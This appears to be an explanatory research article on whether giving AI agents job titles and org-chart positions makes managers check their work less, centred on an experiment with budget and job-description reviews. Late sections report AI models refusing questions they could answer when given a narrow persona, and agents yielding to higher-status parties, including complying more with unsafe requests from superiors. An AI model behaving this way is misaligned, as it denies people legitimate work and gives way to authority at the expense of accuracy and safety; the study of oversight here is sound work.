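# Whether people challenge AI colleagues less when the AI has a job title and a place in the hierarchy

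## AI agents as named colleagues, and what it means to challenge one

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out work in several steps and take actions along the way, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. Some companies now give agents a job title, a manager and a place on the organisation chart, and call them "digital employees", "AI coworkers" or "teammates". Human staff often still have to approve what these agents produce. The evidence so far conflicts on whether the title and the place on the chart make those staff less likely to check the work, contradict it or report its mistakes.

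### From tool to employee

Researchers have no settled definition of an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, call the existing definitions nebulous. Rather than add another, they use four tests to decide which products to include. The software must do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into smaller ones, which in practice means making at least three calls to other programs without step-by-step instructions. It must have write access to a computer so that it can change things. It must also handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, describes agents more plainly as AI tools that run in a loop until they reach a goal.

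As the software does more, the person's role changes. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale of roles that runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator sees each step as it happens, while an approver mostly sees finished work and a request to approve it. The AI's job title might matter to a person in the approver role.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, define an AI employee as an agent to which an organisation has assigned a standardised role, for example by granting it data access, a set of tasks or some authority to act. They note that the underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that a person operates directly. Their example is Heath Ledger, an invented agent in the finance department of a mid-sized firm. It has a job title, a job description and monthly performance reviews, and staff reach it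 through a shared inbox or chat thread. When an invoice arrives, the software extracts the vendor, amount and due date, looks for the matching purchase order, and drafts a memo that lists any discrepancies and recommends approving, rejecting or holding the payment. It can request a missing document or schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run without human involvement, but a human manager has to sign off before any money is released.

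The same program could be presented as a colleague with a name, a title and an inbox, or sit behind a button marked "process invoices". A role label is the description that accompanies an AI system's output, and researchers can vary it without changing the output. Wiles and colleagues gave finance managers one of three introductions to the same budget documents. In the first, the manager had drafted them with a recently adopted AI tool. In the second, the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organization chart. In the third, they came from Alex, a recent human hire with the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart. The AI employee label therefore combined the word "employee" with a name, a reporting line and six months of service, much as it would in a real firm.

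### What companies have done

By October 2025, the US bank BNY had more than 100 digital employees with performance reviews, human managers, email addresses and logins, according to *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (Axios, 2025). BNY's own account, *AI In the Next Phase*, says they have "distinct personas, credentials and supervisors" and places some of them on payment teams beside human staff. By February 2026 there were 134. Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, reported that these workers have roles and that the bank evaluates their performance, but that they have no names. So even a firm that has embraced the idea of digital employees may give them some features of human employment and not others. The bank's head of payment operations told Picker and Shah that she oversaw nine digital employees as well as thousands of people.

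One of BNY's agents answers clients' questions about payments. In an example from Microsoft's profile of the bank, a funds manager in Hong Kong emails at 2 a.m. New York time to ask why a transfer has not settled. The software pulls records from several systems, drafts a reply in a suitable tone and queues it for a human manager at the bank. The behaviour at issue is what the bank's manager does with the draft, and whether that would change if the draft came from "the payments tool".

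Vendors now sell AI agents as colleagues. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, a platform with which companies can "hire AI coworkers", and modelled it on how firms onboard people, train them and give them feedback. In June, Microsoft's *From Building Agents to Working with Them* (2026) announced "autopilot agents", which have their own user accounts, with email, a calendar, access to the Teams chat software and a place in the organisation chart. The first sample agent, a "workstream manager", logs the commitments people make in a group chat and follows up on overdue work.

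Some of these features have little to do with making software resemble a person. Microsoft issues a separate identity to every agent built on the platform, including those with no job or place on an organization chart, so that administrators can see each agent and limit what it can access.

The best-known attempt to give AI agents formal employee status ended within three days. On July 9, 2024, the chief executive of Lattice, a human-resources software company, announced that it would be the first to give "digital workers" official employee records. Franklin (2024), in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment*, promised that customers would be able to onboard these workers, train them, set them goals and performance metrics, and assign them a manager. A screenshot showed a digital worker named Piper on an organisation chart. On July 12, the company added a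 note to the post saying that the idea had raised questions "that have no answers yet" and that it would not pursue digital workers in the product any further. Fortune (2024) attributed the reversal to a surge of online criticism. Many critics asked whether Lattice was equating AI tools with human employees, according to HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains 'big misunderstanding' over AI rollout* (2024).

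The practice continued after the episode, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, described it as more popular than before. Of the managers Wiles and colleagues surveyed, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its org chart.

### Two meanings of normalization

When people say AI colleagues are becoming normal, they may mean either of two things. One is that organisations formally recognise them by creating a record, a title or a box on the organisation chart. A firm can do this quickly without changing the software. Wiles and colleagues take a listing on the chart as a sign that "AI employee" is a real category inside a firm, not just a manner of speaking.

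The other meaning is habit, which grows out of repeated use and doesn't require the AI to have a title or a place in the hierarchy. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it. One described examining the system's work at first, then deciding to "offload this" once it was evidently doing well. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar drift among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% across each reviewer's earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% across the latest tenth.

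Lattice's plan would have reversed the order, with formal recognition on the first day and habit later, if at all. In real firms the two tend to occur together. Wiles and colleagues found that managers whose firms list AI agents on organisation charts were also more likely to use generative AI every week, so a simple comparison between firms with and without such charts cannot separate the effect of the title from the effect of habit.

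A third phrase, "normalization of deviance", implies a judgement that "habit" does not. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined it for organisations that relax a safety standard, see no harm result and make the relaxed standard part of their culture; the usual example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The programmer Simon Willison relays an argument by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that companies are doing this with AI output, treating it as reliable when it is not. That may be right in many cases, but the phrase implies that the old standard was correct, and a person who checks an agent less after a hundred good results may have learned how reliable it is.

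### Four ways to challenge an agent

Here, "challenging" an agent means checking its work, disagreeing with it or overriding it, correcting it, or reporting its error to someone else. Suppose the agent Heath Ledger recommends paying an invoice whose price does not match the purchase order. A manager who opens the purchase order is checking, and one who refuses to sign is disagreeing. Changing the agent's instructions so that later memos flag such mismatches is correcting, and telling the financial controller about the fault is reporting.

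Any of these can happen without the rest. A manager can hold the payment on a hunch, without checking anything. A manager can also correct the figure by hand and tell nobody, so the invoice is right but the agent keeps making the same mistake for everyone else. Checking takes time but is private, while reporting may take only a minute but is visible to colleagues, perhaps including the executive who introduced the agent. A job title could plausibly discourage one without affecting the other.

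Anthropic's study of people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, found that step-by-step approval fell with experience while interruptions rose. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the figure was above 40% after some 750 sessions. Over the same span, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. A researcher who had recorded only one of these measures would have given a misleading account.

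The measures of the code reviewers' scrutiny also conflict. As they approved more, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, which suggests less scrutiny. But the median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think a longer queue is a more likely explanation for this increase than more careful reviewing.

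People can check an AI agent's work and still miss its errors. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained "silent" defects, which the automatic checks did not catch. Participants often missed these while feeling highly confident. Many had tested the code, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some produced evidence of it but misread it. When the error came with a visible failure, people readily noticed that something was wrong.

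Escalation, which means passing work to another reviewer or a superior before approving it, fits awkwardly among the four acts because it can either express a well-founded doubt or leave the checking to somebody else. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers at firms with AI agents on the organization chart asked for additional review more often under the "employee" label but caught fewer errors.

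### Why more challenge is not always better

When an agent is usually right, challenging everything it says wastes effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the research on this point and adopts a definition under which people rely on advice appropriately when they can tell whether it is correct and act accordingly. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is something they feel. For example, a person may distrust a system but still follow its advice because the deadline is in an hour.

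The number of times a reviewer challenges an agent doesn't show whether the challenges were correct. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. A reviewer who rejects only the five wrong ones agrees with the agent 95% of the time and makes no errors. A second reviewer who rejects five of the right ones instead also agrees 95% of the time, but makes ten errors by accepting five wrong recommendations and rejecting five right ones. Approving everything unread would have led to only five errors.

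For this reason, Raees and Papangelis's review excluded studies that recorded only people's accuracy, their agreement with the AI or how often they switched to its answer. Of 729 search results, 22 studies met all the review's criteria. The same problem affects Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers, which had no direct measure of whether the agents' code was improving. If it was, some of the rise in approvals was sensible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends one remedy, which is to plant known errors in an agent's output and record whether the reviewer finds them. It is hard to attribute a missed planted error to justified confidence in the agent.

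### The question in three parts

The most direct thing to test is whether people let through a different number of errors when identical work is attributed to an "employee" rather than a "tool". Ibrahim and colleagues write that organisations can foster overreliance on AI systems by treating them as authoritative, because this signals that oversight is unnecessary. A job title might have the same effect, or people might see it as marketing and ignore it.

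Seniority is a separate matter, and the examples so far offer little evidence about it because nearly all of them put the agent at the bottom of the hierarchy. BNY's digital employees have human supervisors, and ALEX-3 was a direct report. Microsoft's workstream agent is a partial exception because, although it answers to a human manager, it also follows up on other people's overdue tasks, which is part of a boss's job. People might respond differently to an agent with the title of senior analyst or team lead than to one presented as a junior, even if the software were the same.

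Advisers disagree about how to design the agent's role. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, with clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, while humans stay responsible for oversight. O'Donnell dismisses the employee title as a branding exercise that makes the people around the software worse at their jobs. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group, a co-author of the experiment with ALEX-3, told Rogelberg that he does not object to naming AI systems or putting them on the organisation chart, so long as firms manage the change in behaviour that follows. These positions are closer than they sound, because a firm could adopt every safeguard Fuller lists and still call the agent a tool, or give it a name and a title and make one person answerable for each thing it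 produces. Experiments can settle which of these combinations keeps people checking the agent's work.

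## Why a job title could change how closely people check

A job title does not change an invoice or the memo that comes with it, so if it changes how closely a manager reads the memo, it must do so by changing the manager's expectations about who will be blamed for a mistake, how likely a mistake is, and how people will react to an objection. Psychologists, economists and sociologists had theories about such expectations long before AI agents existed. Most of these theories give some reason to think that an agent with a title would get less scrutiny than a plain tool, but there is also a good case for the opposite.

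### When checking is worth the trouble

The theories are easier to compare with the help of a simple rule. Suppose that a reviewer checks a piece of work only if

s × p × d × L > c

Here s is the share of the blame the reviewer expects to bear if an error gets through, p is their estimate of the chance that the work contains one, and d is the chance that checking would catch it. L is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the burden of checking, including time and awkwardness. The left-hand side is the loss the reviewer can expect to spare themselves by checking.

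The numbers below are invented. In every row d is 0.5 and L is 1,000.

| What changes | s | p | Value of checking to the reviewer | c | Does the reviewer check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 25 | 22 | Yes |
| The reviewer expects less of the blame | 0.4 | 0.10 | 20 | 22 | No |
| The reviewer thinks errors are rarer | 0.5 | 0.08 | 20 | 22 | No |
| Objecting would be awkward | 0.5 | 0.10 | 25 | 26 | No |

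A title could therefore stop people from checking by making them feel less responsible (a lower s), think an error is less likely (a lower p), or expect more social friction from checking (a higher c).

For this reviewer, the benefit of checking was already close to its cost. If the loss were 10,000, checking would be worth 250 and none of these changes would matter, so a title should make the most difference to routine work with moderate stakes. Unlike the reviewer, the firm bears the whole loss, so a check is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 to it, more than the cost in every row. But if the agent actually makes errors only 4% of the time, a check is worth only 20 to the firm, and the reviewer is right to skip it.

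Real reviewers do not do this arithmetic, and the rule omits some factors. A person reviewing the work of a "senior tax analyst" might doubt their own ability to find a mistake, which would lower d. They might also pass the file to someone else, which takes less time than reading it and shifts some of the blame.

### Responsibility

Felt accountability is how much a person expects to have to answer for a result. Wiles and colleagues draw on Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) for the idea that people examine things more carefully when they expect others to evaluate their judgment. A manager who signs off on a tool's output may feel that the work is their own, as with a spreadsheet. If the same output comes from an "employee", the manager may feel more like a supervisor, and it seems natural to blame any mistake on whoever produced the work.

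An AI agent cannot meaningfully take the blame, because nobody can discipline it or withhold its bonus. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", in which people see the system as responsible but only humans and the organisation can be held to account. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

Managers in general may not think like this. One who expects trouble might reason that the firm can't dismiss software, so the person who approved the payment will take all the blame. That would raise s and lead to more checking. Much probably depends on what happened after the last mistake. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers at firms with AI agents on the org chart did shift blame towards the system, but they were judging a hypothetical error rather than recalling a real one.

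Accountability does not always make people more careful. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that it nearly always affects decisions, but not always for the better. When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest thing to do is adopt that view. They are more likely to anticipate objections and criticise their own reasoning when they do not know the audience's view and have not yet committed to a position. If a manager's boss has just announced the new digital colleague with great enthusiasm, having to answer to that boss could make the manager less willing to find fault with it.

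How closely people check also depends on what they have to answer for. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) distinguish accountability for making an error from accountability for failing to check for one. An agency can apply both when a human analyst drafts a report, but when software drafts it, the people working on it can be held accountable only for failing to check. An organisation that has always relied on accountability for making errors may not be in the habit of holding people accountable for checking.

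### Estimated error

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a model of why a boss with the power to refuse may still approve nearly everything. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The boss can overrule him if she has learned enough to know better. If she hasn't, she does best to "rubber-stamp" his proposal, because she might otherwise pick something worse.

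The boss's expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

With probability E she informs herself and gets B, the value of her favourite project. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e and whose favourite project gives her, on average, a fraction α of B. The last term, g(E), is the disutility of her effort. Collecting the terms in E shows that, before subtracting g(E), each additional unit of E is worth (1 − αe) × B to her. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that α is 0.8. If she thinks the subordinate is informed half the time, the value of finding out for herself is 0.6B. If she thinks he is informed 90% of the time, it falls by more than half, to 0.28B.

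A title would matter in this model if the boss took it as a sign that an agent was better informed or that its recommendations would suit her better. The model also suggests that real authority can pass to an agent without any title. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift control to subordinates, and note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. A manager with 200 AI-drafted memos to review is in much the same position, whether they come from a named agent or an unnamed tool. Any study of real firms has to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the volume of work.

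Sociologists offer a different explanation, that people stop estimating the chance of error at all. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many parts of an organisation's formal structure rest on categories that people take for granted as legitimate, whatever their effect on the work. A hospital has a surgery department and a firm has an accounting department because that is what such organisations have. On this view, once "AI accounts-payable specialist" is an ordinary box on the organisation chart, asking whether the AI can do the job becomes as odd as asking whether the accountant in the next box can.

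Wiles and colleagues infer from this that the label should matter mainly at firms that already list agents on their charts, and that managers elsewhere may treat it as empty talk. Meyer and Rowan also contrast organisations whose output is easy to evaluate with those, such as schools, whose output is not, and they expect the second group to rely on confidence instead of inspection. By that logic, a title should reduce checking less for an invoice, whose price can be compared with the purchase order, than for a job description or a strategy memo. This stretches the original argument, which was about why whole organisations look alike and avoid evaluation, to cover one reviewer checking one document.

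There is some direct evidence that a label can raise people's opinion of a machine. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon describe studies in which people rated the content on a "specialist" television set higher than the content on a "generalist" one. A television set has no expertise in what it shows, so the label gave them no good reason for the higher rating.

### Social cost

A reviewer who finds a mistake has to tell somebody, and one who dreads that conversation may prefer not to look. In the invented example, the reviewer had a 5% chance of finding an error (0.10 × 0.5). If they would pay 80 to avoid the conversation, that adds 4 (0.05 × 80) to the cost of checking, raising it from 22 to 26.

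*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of social influence. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality, so it affects how likely they think a colleague is to be wrong. Normative influence leads people to conform to what others expect of them, even if they privately disagree, so it makes challenging a colleague socially harder.

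Their experiment shows how strong normative influence can be. They gave 101 students the easy task of matching the lengths of lines after seeing three other people's answers. On 12 of every 18 judgments, all three answers were wrong. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and saw the others' answers only as lights on a panel, which an accomplice controlled. Students working as individuals made an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of the false answers. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.47. The reward was for accuracy, but it also gave the students a group to be loyal to, and seven of the 15 in this condition mentioned feeling obligated to the others.

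Two other results are relevant to the design of approval work. Students made more errors face to face than behind partitions (7.08 against 5.92). They made far fewer when they first wrote down their own answer and signed it, knowing that they would hand it in (2.52 face to face and 1.38 behind partitions). A reviewer who sees an agent's recommendation before forming an opinion has made no such commitment.

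The students believed that there were people behind the lights, so their behaviour doesn't show whether people would feel an obligation to a computer. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply social rules to machines without thinking, even though they know that machines have no feelings. This theory is called "Computers Are Social Actors". In one of the studies behind it, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when the same computer asked the questions than when a different one did.

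Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested something close to a job title. They had 56 students rank 12 items by their importance for survival in the desert, discuss the list with a computer and then rank the items again. A fixed formula generated the computer's ranking from each student's first one, so the two rankings differed to the same extent for everyone. Half the students were told that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were individuals working with a computer of another colour. Separately, half were told that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and the rest that they would be evaluated only on their own work.

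The team name had no detectable effect on how far the students moved towards the computer's ranking. The sample could have been too small to reveal a small effect, although Nass and colleagues thought that unlikely. Shared evaluation made students move further towards the computer's ranking (F = 10.80, p < 0.001) and rate its information as better and friendlier. If the result carries over to offices, managers could be more reluctant to contradict an agent when they are scored on the joint output of the human and the agent, while calling the agent a teammate may have little effect.

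The theory may no longer hold. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a 2023 direct replication of the politeness study, found no sign that people were polite to the computer, and suggested that people respond socially only to technology that is still new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts that the effect may be short-lived but expects it to apply to chatbots, which are newer and give much stronger social cues than a 1990s desktop did. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) relays another possibility, that people with enough experience develop separate habits for dealing with machines and stop applying the ones they use with each other. In that case, how people treat an AI employee in the first months would be a poor guide to how they treat it in later years.

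Inspection can also be awkward. Meyer and Rowan write that it violates the assumption that everyone is acting competently and in good faith, and so lowers morale. Human colleagues may take offence when somebody rechecks their work. An AI agent won't, but rechecking its work might offend the executive who put it on the organisation chart.

### Why an AI could be easier to contradict

People may challenge an AI agent more than a human colleague because it has no career or feelings to protect. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) treats it as obvious that insults do not hurt an AI assistant. If so, corrections should not hurt it either. An agent also will not give its critic a bad performance review or stop inviting them to lunch. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) suggest that the norms of human relationships may not carry over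 to AI, partly because it probably lacks conscious experience and does not get tired. A manager who might hesitate to send a tired analyst's draft back for a fifth time has no such reason to hesitate with an AI agent's draft.

Under the rule, the burden of checking a human colleague's work might be 26, including 4 for awkwardness, while the burden of checking an AI's is 22. With the other numbers as before, the reviewer would check the AI's work but not the human's. Reporting an AI's error should also be easier, since it gets nobody into trouble.

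The other two routes can also lead to more checking. The word "employee", and especially "junior", may remind managers that new staff make mistakes, whereas they may trust a "tool" as they would a calculator. That would raise p. And since the firm can't punish the agent, the human approver may expect to take all the blame, which would raise s.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the AI employee with different things. A reviewer could find it easier to contradict than a human colleague and still check it less than a tool, because challenging a tool has no social consequences at all. The two predictions conflict only when "employee" is compared with "tool", and the result there depends on whether managers think of a new recruit who needs watching or a colleague who can be trusted with the work.

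A reviewer's objection to an AI agent may also reach the people behind it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether computer users respond to the machine itself or to an unseen programmer. In a company, the person behind the agent might be the vice-president who bought it, who can retaliate. Earp and colleagues make a similar point when they call human-AI relationships "layered", with the AI's provider as a third party. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Meta is developing an AI version of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to talk to employees in his place. An employee who disagrees with it may reasonably wonder who will read the conversation. How much this concern matters depends a good deal on whether people speak up more readily to algorithmic leaders than to human ones, which researchers have since tested.

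### What an AI's title tells its reader

A job title is an imperfect sign of a person's competence. Some senior analysts are worse than some juniors, but a senior analyst has usually done the work for years and persuaded somebody to promote them. Professions also have checks from outside the firm. Meyer and Rowan note that licensing, certification and schooling control an occupation alongside direct inspection of the work. A reviewer who trusts a chartered accountant's figures is relying on a system that would have removed many of the bad accountants.

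Whoever deploys an AI agent chooses its title, and the same model can be called "senior" in one deployment and "junior" in another. A firm could make the title informative, for instance by reserving "senior" for agents whose error rate has stayed below 2% over 1,000 audited cases. Unless the reviewer knows of such a rule, the title alone is no reason to lower p from 0.10 to 0.08, although that small change was enough to end the checking in the example.

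A job title might improve a model's performance if it also goes into the model's instructions, because a model told that it is an expert might perform like one. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice to assign roles to their models. *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (December 2025), tested this on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used 198 PhD-level science questions, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%, and 300 hard questions in engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of 12 prompts. One prompt assigned no persona, eight described a world-class expert in some field, and three described a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

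On the science questions, no expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt for any model. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child. This raised its accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, which Basil and colleagues regard as a quirk of that model. On the other set, expert personas significantly improved only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made modest gains with five of the personas, including 8.9 points with the engineering expert. Matching the expert to the subject did not generally help.

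All three low-knowledge personas reduced o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the role of an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually citing a lack of expertise. A narrow job title in the prompt might therefore make an agent refuse work it could do.

The tests do not support the idea that a grander title produces better answers. However, the models tested are now well behind the best, answering multiple-choice questions is very different from running an accounts department, and the tests did not include ordinary workplace ranks such as "junior analyst". Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote the report, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas remain very useful for other purposes, and the article mentions tone and presentation. This makes a reviewer's job harder, since an agent may sound more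 like an expert without being right more often.

### When the title changes how the model behaves

A role in the prompt can also affect how a model treats the other party in a conversation. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (ACL 2026), Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi gave pairs of AI agents unequal positions and let them talk for up to 15 turns. The 14 pairs of roles included manager and employee, lead developer and junior developer, and chief financial officer and accountant. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the character pairs they examined.

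In all six models, an agent was more likely to persuade the other agent when it had the higher status. The gap ranged from 1.6 percentage points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 6.4 for Phi-3. With GPT-5, persuasion succeeded 18.2% of the time when the persuader had the higher status and 15.7% when it had the lower. Agents also complied more often with unsafe requests from a superior. GPT-4.1 complied 9.8% of the time with a superior and 6.1% otherwise, and GPT-5 complied 7.4% and 5.2% of the time. High-status speakers played by the two GPT models used "we" more and "I" less than their subordinates, as human leaders tend to.

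The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The paper gives different figures for some models in different places, and GPT-5 judged who had been persuaded, agreeing with human annotators about 80% of the time. Both parties were models, so the results do not show that a person would defer to an AI with a senior title. It is also unclear whether the high-status agents argued better or the low-status ones gave in more easily.

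If an AI agent in a subordinate role gives way too readily to its human manager, a manager who questions a correct figure may get an apology and an incorrect replacement. The agent's agreement would then be poor evidence that the objection was sound. *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Manjunath as saying that an AI deployed as a junior analyst "inherits a social position" and the pressures that go with it.

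Instructions can weaken the effect, but they can also make an agent reject nearly every argument. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 to show no authority bias, the gap in persuasion success between higher-ranked and lower-ranked agents shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2. But the success rates themselves were only 1.8% and 1.6%, and an agent that is this hard to persuade is no better at telling a good objection from a bad one.

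In a real deployment, a title can change both the agent's output and the reader's attitude to it. If staff at one firm catch fewer errors from an AI called an "employee" than staff at another firm catch from one called a "tool", that may be because the two systems made different errors.

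## The experiment that gave managers an "AI employee" to supervise

Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ruled out that explanation by giving managers in human resources (HR) and finance the same documents, with the same errors, and changing only what they were told about who wrote them. According to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles came across the practice of treating AI agents like real employees at a conference, where two HR executives said it was a way to raise productivity.

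Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee made no detectable difference to how well they caught errors. Managers whose firms already list AI agents on an organisation chart did catch fewer errors when the AI was called an employee, and they more often asked for somebody else to check the work. Headlines focused on this group, but the evidence about it is weaker than they suggest.

### Five documents and three stories

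Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives through a firm that finds professionals for business research. All worked in the private sector and reviewed job descriptions or budgets at least once a quarter. They first filled in a survey, which asked whether their company lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts. They also checked a short document, which gave the researchers a baseline score for each person. About a week later, 857 of them came back for the experiment, and the researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check. That left 813 people, of whom 261 read about an AI tool, 274 about an AI employee and 278 about a human.

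The March 2026 draft paper dates the experiment to January 2025. That must be a mistake, because the study's entry in a public trial registry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), gives the dates as 9–16 January 2026.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. They could highlight, flag and comment on anything that looked wrong. Depending on the story they were given, the drafts came from a tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex.

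Most managers correctly identified afterwards who had written the drafts, with 76% doing so in the tool group and about 89% in the AI employee group. Wiles and colleagues kept the rest in the analysis, which is the right choice in a randomised experiment but makes any effect of the label look slightly smaller.

### How the researchers scored a review

Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer flagged. In symbols, with TP for errors correctly flagged, FP for flags on passages that were fine and FN for errors missed:

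precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly, precision is 8/12 (0.67), recall is 8/20 (0.40) and F1 is 0.50. The tool group's averages were similar, with precision of 0.71, recall of 0.41 and F1 of 0.48. Even without being told that the AI was an employee, experienced managers with 20 minutes to review five documents missed more than half the errors on average.

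F1 combines precision and recall because either one can be high even when a manager reviews poorly. A manager who flags every line has perfect recall. One who flags only a single obvious mistake has perfect precision, but a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. Managers who flagged nothing have no F1 score, so the accuracy results cover 713 of the 813 people.

F1 measures what managers found, which isn't quite the same as how hard they looked. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass describes the result as a 16% reduction in "monitoring intensity", but the 16% is a fall in F1. A manager who skipped pages could get the same score as one who read every page less critically.

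The researchers also asked two questions about escalation. The first was whether the manager would like someone else to review the documents too. Nearly everyone in the tool group said yes, so the answers were not much use. For the second question, a manager who said yes would gain three tickets, the experiment's reward, if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lose three if they had caught more than half. Saying no changed nothing. A manager who wanted tickets should therefore have said yes whenever they thought they had probably missed most of the errors. Only 46% of the tool group said yes, although managers caught well under half the errors on average.

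Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and "other".

### No average effect on errors caught

The average F1 score was 0.003 lower with the "AI employee" label than with the "tool" label (standard error 0.019). This null result is fairly informative because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average fall of more than about 8%. Requests for a costly second review rose by two percentage points, with a much wider interval, from a fall of about six points to a rise of about eleven.

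The share of accountability that managers assigned to the AI rose by three percentage points on average, from about 14%, but this increase is significant only at the 10% level. The share they assigned to themselves hardly changed from 59%.

Wiles and colleagues found that the "AI employee" label had no significant average effect on whether managers wanted to adopt AI tools, wanted to learn about them, felt excited about them or worried about their own jobs. Executives who give AI agents a job title often hope it will make staff keener to use them, but enthusiasm had little room to grow in this experiment because about 90% of the tool group already wanted to adopt AI. Job worry was at 21%, so it could have moved substantially, but the label changed it by less than one percentage point.

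The "AI employee" label made managers more comfortable with the idea of managing one. In the tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and the figure was 11 points higher among managers who had just spent 20 minutes supervising an assistant with that label. But they were less willing to give the assistant authority than managers whose assistant was labelled human. When asked how much decision-making power an assistant like theirs should have, 43% of the tool group favoured at least partial authority. The human label raised that share by 23 points. The AI employee label raised it by about six points, an increase that could easily be chance.

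### Managers at firms with AI agents on the chart

The average combines different results from two kinds of firm. At firms with no AI agents on an org chart, F1 was 0.015 higher with the "employee" label than with the tool label, a difference well within the range of chance. At firms with agents on an org chart, F1 was 0.069 lower with the "employee" label, a drop of about 16% from 0.44. The table gives the estimates for this second group, with the tool label as the baseline.

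| Outcome at firms with AI agents on a chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Change with "human employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.052 |
| Recall | 0.37 | −0.071 | +0.053 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.077 | +0.021 |
| Asked for costly second review | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Accountability: the manager | 51 | −9 | +6 |
| Accountability: the AI system | 19 | +8 | no AI in this story |
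| Accountability: the team | 21 | +3 | +7 |

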